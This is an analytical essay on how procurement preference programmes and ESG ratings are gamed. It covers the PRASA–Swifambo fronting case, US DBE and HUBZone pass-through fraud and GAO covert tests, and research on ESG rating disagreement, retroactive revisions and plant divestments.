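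PRASA paid about R2.65 billion, or three quarters of the price, for fewer than a fifth of the locomotives. According to Daily Maverick's figures, Vossloh received R1.87 billion of this. Another R235 million went to the tax authority, leaving roughly R545 million for Swifambo, its parent company and others they paid. The locomotives were too tall for some of the country's lines, and Cox Yeats' *The unlucky purchase* notes that they were taller than Vossloh's specifications allowed.

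A new PRASA board discovered the fraud and asked the High Court to set the contract aside. Swifambo replied that it was an innocent bidder and that PRASA had waited about three years too long. Judge Jacob Francis ruled for PRASA in July 2017. He excused the delay partly because insiders had obstructed the investigation, the Mail & Guardian reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision in 2018, and the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Mining Weekly's *Swifambo appeal has ‘no reasonable prospects of success’*. By then Swifambo was in liquidation. Its liquidators later put the trains up for auction to recover money for PRASA, as Corruption Watch's *The European company that profited from corruption at Prasa* describes.

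### How the judges recognised a front

*Prasa* (Van Wyk, 2017) reports that Judge Francis called Swifambo a "token participant" that had exchanged its B-BBEE points for money. The judge's reasons and those of the appeal court can be turned into questions that an auditor could ask about any partnership. The last column shows how an honest business could give a suspicious answer to each question.

| Question | What the courts found | Honest business with a similar answer |
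|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Vossloh did all of it. Swifambo only had to "accept delivery of locomotives" and hand them over. | A dealer that resells a manufacturer's machines |
| Who appoints the people in charge? | Vossloh controlled appointments to Swifambo's steering committee. | A firm whose lender insists on a say in management |
| Who knows the suppliers? | Swifambo did not know Vossloh's suppliers and had to destroy Vossloh's confidential information after the project. | A buyer that has signed a confidentiality agreement |
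| Which skills or assets changed hands? | None | A buyer of standard goods |
| Could the firm do the job with its own resources? | It had virtually no employees, customers or suppliers. | A start-up with its first large order |

Only the question about appointments tests control directly. The others are about what Swifambo contributed, knew or gained, and a firm can do a lot of work without having any say in decisions. A passive investor with a real veto would do badly on most of these questions and still have control. The case against Swifambo was strong because every answer suggested that it lacked control, and because the contract left it almost nothing to decide, whereas an ordinary dealer at least chooses which machines to stock and what to charge.

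The courts could treat Swifambo as a front without finding that its owners lacked control of the company. The black ownership was apparently real, and the owners' side benefited from the deal, with just over R900 million of PRASA's payments going to Swifambo's parent company, which had not bid. A verifier could therefore have examined Swifambo's shareholders thoroughly, found them in full control of the company and awarded the correct ownership points. To discover the front, someone would have had to read the contract with Vossloh.

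Whether a firm counts as genuine also depends on the purpose of the law. In the tax case, Swifambo's liquidators tried to recover the VAT it had paid, arguing among other things that a shelf company had never carried on a real enterprise. Lenyai rejected this in May 2026 because Swifambo had procured and supplied locomotives over an extended period, and for VAT it did not matter that subcontractors had done the work. The same company could be a front under empowerment law and an enterprise under tax law because VAT is due on a sale whoever builds the goods, while the B-BBEE Act is supposed to change who takes part in business. A substance test therefore has to specify what the firm must do, since the meaning of "a genuine business" varies with the law's purpose.

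### Fronting without a lie or an individual victim

Swifambo argued that nobody had been exploited. Judge Francis rejected this argument. He accepted that the definition does not require an exploited individual, and held that the arrangement exploited black people as a group, whom the Act is meant to benefit. He also held that fronting does not require anyone to misrepresent the arrangement. Officials can be part of the scheme, so requiring proof that an official was deceived would let the fronts with the best connections escape liability.

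For both points he drew on *Esorfranki Pipelines v Mopani District Municipality*, a 2014 Supreme Court of Appeal decision. Officials in that case had conspired to award tenders to a front, and the court treated fronting as a fraud against the policy's intended beneficiaries.

The ruling on exploitation seems right, because many fronts have willing participants. If payment to the black partner were a defence, a large company could avoid liability by paying its front well. Vossloh also had a lawful alternative, which it chose not to use. Werksmans' *Recent high court case clarifies fronting practices* explains that multinationals that do not want to sell shares to black investors can earn ownership points by paying into an approved empowerment programme.

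The ruling on misrepresentation is sound for corrupt tenders, but it means that a firm with an unusual but honest structure cannot protect itself simply by disclosing everything to its verifier and its customers. The firm can ask the B-BBEE Commission for an opinion, but the opinion is not binding. The ruling also means that some fronting falls outside the Act's specific power to cancel contracts. State bodies have that power only if they awarded the contract because of false information that the firm knowingly supplied. If a front tells complicit officials the truth, the state would have to rely on other law to end the contract.

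These rulings carry less weight for criminal cases than Judge Francis's language suggests. He called the arrangement a criminal offence, but he was hearing a civil case, and PRASA had signed the contract 19 months before the offence existed. A court can reasonably consult a later definition when deciding whether the public should keep paying for a corrupt deal, but it cannot use that definition to convict someone of signing the contract, because a new offence cannot apply to past conduct. PRASA's payments continued into 2015, so a prosecutor could argue that the parties were still fronting after the law changed, but a civil judgment does not settle that question.

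### A general clause or a precise list

Gerber and Van Eck agree with the outcome but call the definition broad, vague and ambiguous. Werksmans, a law firm that acted for PRASA and so had no reason to defend Swifambo, also warns that the wording may cover honest empowerment schemes. The worry is reasonable because the general clause, read literally, could cover a manager whose careless paperwork indirectly frustrates one of the Act's provisions. Under the extended meaning of "knowingly", that manager could face prison for something close to negligence.

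However, the clearest mistake in the Swifambo judgment concerned one of the specific situations. Judge Francis found significant limits on the "identity" of suppliers and customers, partly because Swifambo did not know who Vossloh's suppliers were. Gerber and Van Eck trace the rule on such limits to an older one about companies that earn ownership points by selling part of their business to a black-owned firm. The seller could not go on dictating whom the new owners bought from or sold to. The rule protects the black-owned firm's freedom to choose its suppliers and customers. It does not concern whether that firm can see another company's supplier list, which businesses routinely keep confidential.

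Gerber and Van Eck are persuasive on this point, although the court's error probably did not change the result. Swifambo's role was to deliver Vossloh's locomotives, so it had no real choice of supplier, and the rule could have applied to it even on Gerber and Van Eck's reading. Swifambo also lacked the resources to perform the contract, which the definition lists separately. But if other courts follow the literal reading, an ordinary confidentiality clause could become evidence of a crime.

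A list is also easier to design around. Werksmans cites a procurement rule of the time that barred a winning bidder from subcontracting more than 25% of a contract's value to a firm with a lower B-BBEE level, except to capable micro-enterprises. An auditor can easily check that figure. But Swifambo's agreement with Vossloh was for the supply of locomotives, so its lawyers could have argued that it was buying goods, not subcontracting. Judge Francis avoided this argument by looking at the arrangement as a whole and concluding that Swifambo had in effect subcontracted everything. Drafters could add a rule about resale, but a firm would already have used the gap, and the next one might choose a lease or a joint venture.

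The best defence of the general clause is how Judge Francis applied it. As Gerber and Van Eck read the judgment, he tested the specific situations against the general clause instead of treating each as sufficient on its own. An exclusive supply agreement would then be fronting only if it also undermined the purposes of the Act. This gives honest firms some protection, but they would still have to predict how a judge will understand those purposes. That uncertainty is easier to justify when a firm stands to lose a contract or a rating than when a person may go to prison. South Africa uses the same definition for both, and it could reduce the problem by keeping the general clause for civil remedies and limiting the crime to a narrower list of situations.

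### What a better scorecard could not have prevented

PRASA already had ample grounds to reject Swifambo. The company had no valid tax certificate and missed the 70% technical threshold, and PRASA's evaluation committee manipulated the scores to keep it in the contest, according to Van Wyk. The board also approved the contract without the legally required ministerial consent. GroundUp reports that the bid lacked a required empowerment plan and that none of the locomotives would be designed or built in South Africa. These officials would also have ignored the results of a stricter ownership test or a more diligent verifier.

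Corruption also made this case unusually easy to decide. The court noted at the start of its appeal judgment, which Polity reprints, that Swifambo never challenged the evidence that the tender was corrupt and disputed only its own part in the corruption. A court would find it harder to judge a front that had won an honest tender with a plausible contract and a few real employees.

South African law requires state bodies to investigate complaints of fronting. Gerber and Van Eck cite *Viking Pony*, a Constitutional Court case, for this duty. The case was reported in 2011, so the duty is older than the 2013 amendment to which they attribute it. The duty is of little use when the people who receive the complaint are involved. Montana told PRASA's new board that a complaint to the Public Protector, the state's ombudsman, was trivial, and investigators found that records had been hidden or destroyed.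 An outside investigator is therefore essential. The amendment created one, the B-BBEE Commission, which can summon people for questioning and demand documents such as side agreements.

Losing bidders are another possible source of evidence, but they may gain little from coming forward. The company that lost the Mopani tender sued the municipality for lost profits. In *Esorfranki Pipelines (Pty) Ltd v Mopani District Municipality* (2021), the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the company had not established legal causation, even though the municipality had deliberately manipulated the selection to favour a bidder that did not meet the requirements.

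### From a finding to a conviction

The courts in the Swifambo case did not convict anyone of fronting, because PRASA had brought a civil case. The Commission's figures from 2020 do not show what became of its criminal referrals, so they do not establish whether anyone had been convicted of the offence by 2026.

Even a conviction might leave a large front with a profit. If Swifambo had received all of PRASA's R2.65 billion in a single year, and all of it had counted as turnover, the maximum fine of 10% of turnover would have been R265 million. That is about half of the R545 million left after Vossloh and the tax authority had received their shares. Prison, the ten-year ban and an order to repay the money are stronger deterrents. But a ban has little effect on a company set up for one tender, and a company in liquidation may have little money left to repay.

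The Act requires the Commission to refer a matter to prosecutors or the police if it thinks a crime may have occurred, and bars it from publishing its findings on that matter until a prosecution has begun. If prosecutors do nothing, the findings stay secret and the firm can keep bidding with its reputation intact.

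## Procurement preferences and firms that win contracts others carry out

Swifambo's owners may well have controlled their company, and only its agreement with Vossloh showed that it was a front. American transport rules address this problem by testing the firm and the contract separately. A certifier checks who runs the firm, and the agency that pays for the work checks what the firm does on each job.

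### How a pass-through meets the target

The United States runs several preference programmes, which differ in whom they favour and who checks.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged business enterprise (DBE) | Small firms owned and controlled by disadvantaged people, for federally funded transport work | State certifiers |
| 8(a), named after a section of the Small Business Act | Small firms owned by disadvantaged people, tribes or similar groups | Small Business Administration (SBA) |
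| HUBZone | Small firms with their main office and at least 35% of their employees in poor areas | SBA |
| Veteran-owned | Small firms that veterans own and control | SBA |
| Small business | Firms below a size limit for their industry | Self-declaration, open to challenge by competitors |

Suppose a state sets a 10% DBE goal on a $6 million bridge. The prime contractor, which signs the main contract, must award $600,000 of work to DBEs or show that it made a good-faith effort to do so. It signs a $600,000 subcontract for beams with a small certified firm, which buys them for $585,000 from the large manufacturer the contractor would normally use. The state records 10% DBE participation, but the certified firm keeps only $15,000, or 0.25% of the contract's value.

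The prime contractor has won the job, the manufacturer has made its usual sale and the state has met its target, so none of them has much reason to complain. Certified firms that could have done real work lose out, and they may never hear of the arrangement.

### Testing the firm

eCFR's *Participation by Disadvantaged Business Enterprises in Department of Transportation Financial Assistance Programs* (2026) gives the federal definition of a disadvantaged business enterprise (DBE), which has separate tests for ownership and control. Disadvantaged people must own at least 51% of the firm and control its management and daily operations.

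To pass the ownership test, the owner must have put a significant amount of her own money at risk, and her benefits and burdens must roughly match her share. She may borrow to invest, but must have paid at least 15% of the investment from her own funds before the firm applies. If the lender later forgives the loan, the borrowed part stops counting. She may also receive shares as a gift, provided the donor leaves the firm and any business that contracts with it, except businesses that serve it only as landlords or providers of ordinary support services. South Africa's net-value formula has no such condition.

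The control test requires the disadvantaged owner to be "the ultimate decision maker in fact". She must hold the highest office, control the board, understand the business and be able to dismiss anyone she delegates to. The firm's governing documents can't require another owner's consent for ordinary business decisions, though they may require it for a merger or sale of the company. The South African electrician whose founder had to approve every budget would fail this test.

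Certifiers have to interview the owner and key staff, keep an audio recording, visit the office in person or virtually, and go to a job site if there is one. They also examine tax returns, loan agreements and bank signature cards. These checks provide far more evidence than a sworn affidavit, but they still only show what the firm was like on the day of the visit.

### Testing the contract

Certifiers must not consider whether a firm does useful work on its contracts. The agency paying for the project decides that, and it may count a DBE's work only if the firm performs a "commercially useful function". The firm must carry out, manage and supervise its part of the job. If it supplies materials, it must also negotiate the price, decide on quality and quantity, order and pay for the goods, and, if the contract requires it, install them.

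A firm fails if it is merely an extra participant that money passes through to create the appearance of DBE participation. To decide whether it is, the agency has to look at similar transactions, especially ones without DBEs. If contractors normally buy beams directly from the factory, the agency has reason to question a middleman who appears only on projects with a DBE goal.

An agency must also presume that a firm has no useful function if the firm performs or takes responsibility for less than 30% of its contract's cost with its own workforce, or if it subcontracts more than is normal in its trade. On the $600,000 subcontract, the 30% threshold is $180,000. The firm can rebut the presumption with evidence of industry practice, which protects honest firms in trades that subcontract heavily.

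### Counting $1 million of steel

Even a useful firm doesn't always earn full credit. Suppose a project needs steel that costs $1 million delivered, and a DBE supplies it in one of four roles:

| Role | What the DBE does | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Produces the steel items at its own plant | $1,000,000 |
| Regular dealer | Sells steel as its main business, from its own stock or with delivery equipment it owns and operates | $600,000 |
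| Distributor | Regularly sells steel and bears the risk of loss in transit, but has neither sufficient stock nor its own delivery equipment | $400,000 |
| Broker | Arranges the purchase for a fee of $30,000 | $30,000 |

These percentages are conventions and do not measure what the DBE earns. A dealer with a 5% margin keeps $50,000 of the $1 million sale, but the purchase still counts for $600,000. The scale does give the prime contractor almost no credit for using a plain pass-through, because a broker's fee counts for only 3% of what buying from a manufacturer would.

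The credit rules also reward a broker for posing as a dealer or distributor. Passing as a dealer adds $570,000 of credit, but requires stock or trucks that an inspector can look for. Passing as a distributor adds $370,000, and the evidence that the distributor has taken on the risk is a shipping term on a purchase order or bill of lading. A broker could accept that term on paper while the manufacturer privately promised to cover any loss.

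A DBE that installs the steel itself can count the full cost of the material along with its labour, unless it bought the steel from the prime contractor. Some prime contractors wanted those purchases to count too. The Department of Transportation refused because it doubted that a subcontractor supplied by its own customer would be independent.

### Schuylkill and Marikina

Schuylkill Products, a Pennsylvania manufacturer of concrete bridge beams, didn't qualify as a disadvantaged business enterprise (DBE), so for 15 years it used Marikina, a small construction firm in Connecticut, as a pass-through. *Former Owner of Schuylkill Products Pleads Guilty to Largest DBE Fraud* (2010) records that Schuylkill's executives diverted over 300 state and Philadelphia-area transit contracts, worth $136 million, between 1993 and 2008.

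On paper, prime contractors hired Marikina to supply and install beams, but Schuylkill made the beams and its subsidiary CDS installed them. The prime contractors paid Marikina, which kept a small fee that Schuylkill had set and passed the rest to the two companies. Schuylkill's staff used Marikina business cards, email addresses and stationery, and put magnetic Marikina signs on their vehicles. An inspector might have uncovered the scheme by asking the crew who paid their wages, but not by checking only the name on their vehicles.

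ENR's *Ex-Head of Pa. Concrete-Beam Firm Convicted in DBE Fraud Case* reports that a jury convicted Schuylkill's president, Joseph Nagle, on 26 of 30 charges. Marikina's owner, Romeo Cruz, received 33 months in prison and an order to repay the federal transport department $119 million, according to the Justice Department (2014). Cruz had kept only a small part of the money that passed through his firm, so the transport department was unlikely to recover much of the $119 million.

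The state received its bridge beams, which raised the question of what it had lost. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that judges should subtract the value of the work done when they calculate the loss for sentencing. The sentence of the company's co-owner, Ernest Fink, was then reduced from 51 months to 41, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Operating Officer And Co-Owner Of Schuylkill Products Resentenced*. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Stamatios Kousisis and his company in another Pennsylvania case, and ruled that fraud does not require an intent to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors can therefore pursue a pass-through if someone lied to get the contract, even when it delivers good work at a fair price.

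The judge who sentenced Fink called DBE fraud "pervasive in the construction industry", according to the Justice Department. Her remark is not an estimate of how common the fraud is, because a judge sees the cases that prosecutors bring.

### The firms that did not exist

Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested HUBZone certification by applying on behalf of four firms with fictitious owners and employees (Kutz and Causseaux, 2008, *Hubzone Program*). They gave the addresses of a part-time office suite, two rented mailboxes and a Starbucks as the firms' main offices. The SBA certified all four within two to five weeks. It asked only one for supporting documents, and the investigators forged a lease, an identity card, utility records and cancelled cheques.

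The SBA then began asking for more documents, and GAO tried again. GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2010) describes four invented firms with offices listed at the Alamo, a Florida storage unit, a Texas city hall and one other place. The SBA requested tax returns, birth certificates, leases, payroll records and bank statements showing each wage payment. The investigators forged what they needed with ordinary software. Three of the four firms obtained certificates, two after seven months and one after 14.

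The fourth firm was not certified because the SBA repeatedly said it had not received documents that GAO had sent, and the investigators gave up. The agency didn't expose any of the eight fictitious firms across both rounds. Requiring more documents multiplied the waiting time without improving detection, because nobody checked them against anything outside the file. Searching for a firm's address online or visiting it would have been enough to expose the deception.

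SBA officials replied that nobody could reasonably expect them to spot such forgeries, that real applicants risk prosecution for false affidavits, and that competitors can protest when an ineligible firm wins a contract. The point about deterrence is fair, since GAO's investigators had no reason to fear prison. Their success shows how easily a determined liar could get in, but not how many do. However, the risk of prosecution depends on someone noticing the lie, and SBA could have rejected the Alamo as an office address without detecting any forgery.

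GAO also investigated real firms, and 10 of the 17 in its first investigation did not meet the HUBZone rules. One firm claimed that its main office was a room above a dentist's surgery, where investigators found a computer, a filing cabinet and no employees. GAO had chosen most of the 17 for their location and the value of their contracts, so the proportion cannot be applied to the whole programme. From this and a later investigation, GAO referred 29 firms to the SBA. By March 2010, 16 had lost their certificates, eight had withdrawn, and the SBA had found the other five compliant. Seventeen of the 29 had won over $66 million in new federal contracts within about a year, though not all of these contracts depended on HUBZone status.

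The SBA did better in a later test. In 2021 GAO sent the agency's 8(a) programme four applications that claimed links to invented tribes, and all four were rejected, according to Nextgov's *GAO uses covert testing scheme to assess SBA screening processes* (2022). Of 122 real firms that had been admitted, GAO found one that did not have the link to a recognised tribe that it claimed, SmallGovCon reports. These results are encouraging, but officials can check a tribe's name against government lists, and there is no similar list of who makes a firm's decisions.

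### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The SBA's latest campaign against pass-throughs began with a hidden-camera video that the activist James O'Keefe published in October 2025. In it, an employee of ATI Government Solutions, a tribally owned 8(a) firm, said that the firm did about 20% of the work on its contracts and subcontracted the rest. On a reserved service contract, federal rules generally let a firm pay ineligible subcontractors no more than half of what the government pays it. If the employee was right and the subcontractors were ineligible, ATI may have broken that limit.

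ATI disputes the allegation. It sued the SBA in October 2026, calling the video heavily edited and the speaker a low-level former employee (Kovar, 2026, *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of 'Brazen Abuse'*). ATI says the agency suspended it from federal contracting within a day of deciding to act, without contacting it first, and also suspended six affiliates, four of which had never bid for a contract. The SBA has extended the suspension by six months and declined to comment on the lawsuit. The suspension is temporary and does not establish that ATI was a pass-through. Payroll records and subcontracts could provide much better evidence of that than a video.

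In December 2025 the SBA ordered an audit of the entire 8(a) programme, which has over 4,000 participants. Firms had until 5 January 2026 to submit documents. A legal article on Mondaq advised tribal firms to explain their unusual governance to the auditors, but warned that sending too much could reveal minor irregularities. The advice is sensible, but it means auditors will mostly see the documents firms choose to show them.

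The Congressional Research Service's *SBA's 8(a) Business Development Program* explains that tribal firms can receive larger contracts without competition than firms owned by individuals, whose limit is $4.5 million, or $7 million for manufacturing. This rule helps tribes earn income for their members, and it also makes tribal firms valuable partners for companies that want to avoid bidding.

On 3 October 2025 the Department of Transportation changed the DBE programme so that women and members of certain minorities are no longer presumed to be disadvantaged. Every owner must now write a personal account of specific hardships and denied opportunities, with evidence, and certifiers may not base their decision on race or sex. States must re-evaluate every certified firm. Until a state finishes, its agencies may not set DBE goals on contracts or count any DBE's work, so the steel calculation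 has no practical effect there. The ownership and control tests stayed the same.

The SBA has moved in the same direction. *SBA Proposes Rule Ending Race-Based Eligibility for 8(a) Contracting Program* (Jamison, 2026) reported the proposal in June, and by August applicants faced a new eligibility rule.

### Fraud and the argument over race

Evidence of pass-throughs is little help in deciding whether governments should consider race when they award contracts. HUBZone has no racial criterion, yet it certified a firm with an address at the Alamo. The amount of fraud or fronting in a programme also doesn't determine whether it is constitutional.

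Opponents of race-based preferences object that such preferences treat people as members of groups, so that a prosperous minority owner can benefit while a poor white owner cannot. Contractors who didn't qualify, commenting on DBE rules that the Department of Transportation proposed in 1997, also called the programme a quota system in practice, saying that agencies insisted on numerical goals and did not take good-faith efforts seriously. Courts have increasingly accepted the constitutional objection to race-based preferences. Curran and Bell (2026), in *Builders need to be prepared for uneven state, federal DBE rules*, report that in July a federal court permanently barred Houston from applying the race-conscious parts of its contracting programme. They add that some states are resisting the federal retreat.

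Supporters answer that discrimination in lending, insurance and subcontracting still keeps capable minority firms out of public work, and that these firms often can't document each refusal. They add that a DBE goal is not a fixed quota, since a prime contractor can win without meeting it. They see Schuylkill as a reason to enforce the rules, because an ineligible company took work that eligible firms might have won. Studies of discrimination and of what happens to firms when preferences end would be better evidence for this dispute than fraud rates, since neither side's case depends on how common fraud is.

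### Canada and Australia

Canada has reserved some federal contracts for Indigenous businesses since 1996, and now aims to award them at least 5% of the value of its contracts. To join the federal directory, a firm has generally had to be at least 51% Indigenous-owned and under Indigenous control. On a reserved contract, Indigenous firms must also do at least 33% of the work by value, so a firm with a $1 million contract can lawfully pass $670,000 of the work to non-Indigenous companies. This rule resembles the American 30% presumption, but a Canadian firm can count work by Indigenous subcontractors toward the 33%.

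Australians call fronting in Indigenous procurement "black cladding". Since 2015 the federal government has set targets for buying from Indigenous firms, and for years a firm needed only 50% Indigenous ownership to qualify. With an equal split, the Indigenous owner might be unable to decide anything without the other owner's agreement. Supply Nation, the non-profit that keeps the main directory of Indigenous firms, has offered a stricter certificate for firms with 51% Indigenous ownership, management and control.

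In February 2025 the government announced that from July 2026 firms would have to be at least 51% First Nations "owned or controlled". If ownership alone is enough, a firm can still qualify with a 51% shareholder who makes no decisions, and the change will mainly remove firms with an exact 50–50 split. Allowing control as an alternative to ownership could help a business whose Indigenous founder runs it but has sold shares to raise money. Requiring both, as the American DBE rules do, would stop more fronts but exclude that founder.

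### Whether tighter tests exclude genuine firms

The rules exclude some firms run in good faith, though none of these investigations measured how many. If a married couple own and run a business equally but only one of them is eligible, the DBE rules require the other to transfer enough of the investment to bring the eligible spouse to 51%. If a father gives his daughter the family firm but stays on as an employee, the gift does not qualify, even if she makes every decision.

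American officials have sometimes avoided this problem by limiting credit instead of refusing it. The Department of Transportation once proposed that a DBE haulier must own half the trucks it used on a contract, but hauliers objected that they commonly lease trucks. The current rules require a firm to own and operate at least one truck, and restrict the credit for trucks leased with drivers from ineligible companies. In the regulation's example, a DBE uses two of its own trucks, two from another DBE and six from an ineligible company. It can receive full credit for the four DBE trucks and four of the others, but credit for only its fee or commission on the remaining two.

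Re-evaluating every firm is much less targeted. Washington, DC began accepting submissions on 24 April 2026, according to DDOT's *DBE Program*, more than six months after the federal freeze began. In the meantime, honest firms there, like any fronts, lost the benefit of their certificates. Law360's *New SBA Rule May Send Applicants Back To Square One* reports that the new 8(a) rule has led some applicants to consider starting again under a largely untested standard of evidence. Small firms are the least able to pay for lawyers and withstand the delay.

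GAO's covert tests could not detect this harm because all the invented firms were ineligible. Measuring it would require submitting applications from eligible firms with untidy records and counting the rejections. GAO abandoned one application in 2010 after its papers kept disappearing, and an honest owner might have given up for the same reason, which gives some idea of what such a test would find.

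## ESG ratings and improvement on paper

Unlike procurement certifiers, which examine firms that apply to them, ESG rating agencies grade thousands of companies, most of which never asked for a grade. The ratings cover issues ranging from water use to board independence. Investors pay for them, and funds that follow them attract a lot of money, so a company with a better score may find it easier to raise capital. A company can improve its score by polluting less, but it may also do so by reporting more or by selling a polluting plant.

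### How a rating is built

An ESG rater chooses which topics count, picks indicators for each, and weights the results to produce a single score. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six widely used ratings and found that each used between 38 and 282 indicators. Some indicators record a policy, such as a code of conduct. Others record a disclosure, such as a published carbon emissions figure, or an outcome, such as the number of lawsuits over working conditions.

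Most raters also consider a company's industry. Refinitiv, one of the largest, ranks companies from 0 to 100 (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner 2021, *Is History Repeating Itself?*). It compares their environmental and social records with those of others in the same sector, and their governance with that of others in the same country. An oil company with an environmental score of 90 outranks most other oil companies, but it may pollute far more than a software company with a score of 30.

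Suppose a rater gives emissions a weight of 50%, worker safety 30% and the board 20%. A chemical company ranks at 40, 60 and 90 on these topics, so its score is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 56. It then publishes a safety policy, which lifts its safety rank to 80 and its score to 62, even if just as many workers get hurt. The score could also rise without the company doing anything, if its competitors' records got worse.

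The rater must also decide how to score a figure that a company doesn't report. Refinitiv used to give a missing figure a middling 0.5, but in 2020 it changed this to zero. Under the old rule, a company with a poor record did best by not reporting it. The new rule gives the company a reason to report, because even a bad figure scores at least as well as a missing one. This is useful to investors, but it means that a company's score can improve when it reports more, even if nothing has changed at its factories.

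### Risk to the company or harm to others

Many people assume that an ESG rating measures how much good or harm a company does. Often the rater is trying to measure something else, namely how far environmental and social problems threaten the company's finances. MSCI, another large rater, gives resilience to such risks as one goal of its ratings, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) note in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*

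Rating a company's risk and rating its impact can lead to opposite grades. A flood wall protects a chemical plant's owners against climate change without reducing the plant's emissions, so building one should improve the plant's risk rating but not its impact rating. A factory that legally pollutes a river where nobody can sue may do great harm while posing little risk to its shareholders.

A rater that openly measures risk is therefore not greenwashing when it gives a heavy polluter a good score. The score becomes misleading when a company or fund manager presents it as evidence of clean conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample, which held 97% of the sample's money. Of these prospectuses, 22 gave ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a company without mentioning the financial consequences. Investors in these funds had good reason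 to expect more than risk management.

### Why raters disagree

If raters measured the same thing well, their scores would largely agree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the scores that six ESG rating agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which estimate the well-defined chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99. One ESG rater could place a company in the top 10% while another rated it below average.

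To find out why, the researchers sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and estimated the weight each rater gave to every category. They could then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One rater counts lobbying and another ignores it |
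| Weight | 6% | Two raters count the same topics but rank their importance differently |

Raters could therefore adopt the same weights and still disagree almost as much. The study also found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, which suggests that an analyst's general impression of a company affects grades that are supposed to be separate. The main results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with 2017 data from five of the raters.

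Disagreement between ESG ratings makes greenwashing easier, since a company can advertise its best rating and ignore the rest, but it does not prove that any company is greenwashing. Disagreement also weakens the reward for real improvement, because a company that cuts its accident rate may move up in one rating but not in another.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose having governments impose a standard formula for ESG ratings because it would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They also argue that the existing scores, though noisy, contain useful information, especially about stock returns. Their objection to a standard is sensible in light of Goodhart's law, since a company can design its reporting around one official formula more easily than around six that produce different ratings.

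### ESG funds and companies that break the law

Raghunandan and Rajgopal avoided the ratings problem by looking at legal violations. They compared 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same managers between 2010 and 2018. For each year, they calculated what share of each fund's money was in companies that had broken a federal law that year.

| Type of violation | Average for all funds | Difference for ESG funds |
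|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.5% | +2.6 points |
| Labour | 36.9% | +3.8 points |
| Environmental | 15.1% | +1.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Consumer protection | 13.1% | −2.3 points |

Companies in ESG funds had worse records on labour law than those in other funds, but better records on consumer protection. They broke environmental law about as often, but paid higher penalties when they did. ESG funds also preferred companies that disclosed their carbon emissions, though these companies did not emit less.

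The funds did pick companies with higher ESG scores. The researchers found that these scores rose with the amount a company disclosed but had no relation to its legal record or its actual emissions. A fund manager could therefore follow the ratings and still end up with companies that treat their workers worse than average.

These differences are modest, and company size may explain some of them. A retailer with 500 shops has more chances to break a safety rule than one with five, and more staff to write sustainability reports. The main comparison adjusts for each fund's mix of industries but not for the size of the companies it holds. The sample also includes a Vanguard fund that tracks the S&P 500, which the researchers suspected was listed by mistake. They kept it to avoid accusations of handpicking funds, and the results held without it.

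### Past scores that changed

Investors often test a rating by checking whether companies with high scores later earned higher returns. This test assumes that the scores in the database are the ones investors saw at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 twice, in September 2018 and September 2020. The sample had 29,828 annual scores from 72 countries, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Revisionist History in ESG Ratings* (2021).

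Refinitiv changed its method between the two downloads and applied the new one to past years. The median score was 18% lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the observations in the top tenth overlapped between the two versions, so many companies gained or lost ESG leader status retroactively.

The changes also made the ratings look more useful to investors. In the original data, companies with higher environmental and social scores did not earn noticeably higher returns afterwards. In the rewritten data, companies with scores one standard deviation higher earned returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner think Refinitiv's commercial interests are a plausible explanation, since raters compete for investors who want scores that predict returns.

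Refinitiv had announced the change of method in 2020, for a reason unrelated to returns, namely that some indicators matter more in certain industries than in others. The new penalty for missing data could also have produced the pattern innocently. If successful companies publish more data, scoring missing data as zero would raise their rankings in past years too.

But the changes continued. The researchers downloaded the same historical scores in February and March 2021, six weeks apart, and found that 86% of them had changed, mostly by small amounts, though only 6% of companies had any change in the underlying data. Ranking may account for part of this gap, because correcting one company's figures can shift the scores of its competitors. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

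Some of the raw data also changed substantially. The sample's recorded direct carbon emissions for 2011 to 2017 rose from 24.4 billion tonnes in data downloaded in November 2019 to 31.0 billion in data downloaded in February 2021, as Refinitiv added, deleted and revised figures. The changes may well have improved the data, but an investor who had relied on the earlier figures could no longer find them in the current database. In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling a separate subscription to a record of its data as it stood on past dates.

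### Selling a plant and keeping its output

In the cases so far, a company's score changed because of what it reported or how the rater calculated it. A company can also change its score by selling assets. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied American companies that sold polluting plants and found that the sellers' ESG ratings rose while pollution stayed the same.

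They examined 888 deals between 2000 and 2020, involving 1,105 plants. Their pollution data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's releases of hazardous chemicals. They compared the sold plants, before and after the sale, with unsold plants in the same industry and state. Releases did not fall at the sold plants or at the buyers' and sellers' other plants, and the new owners did no more than the old ones to prevent or treat pollution. The test was sensitive enough to detect a small decline.

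A company was about twice as likely to sell a polluting plant after an environmental scandal or fine. The buyers tended to face less pressure, since they were more often private and less often had an ESG rating. They also tended to be the seller's existing suppliers, customers or joint venture partners. Some started doing business with the seller after the deal.

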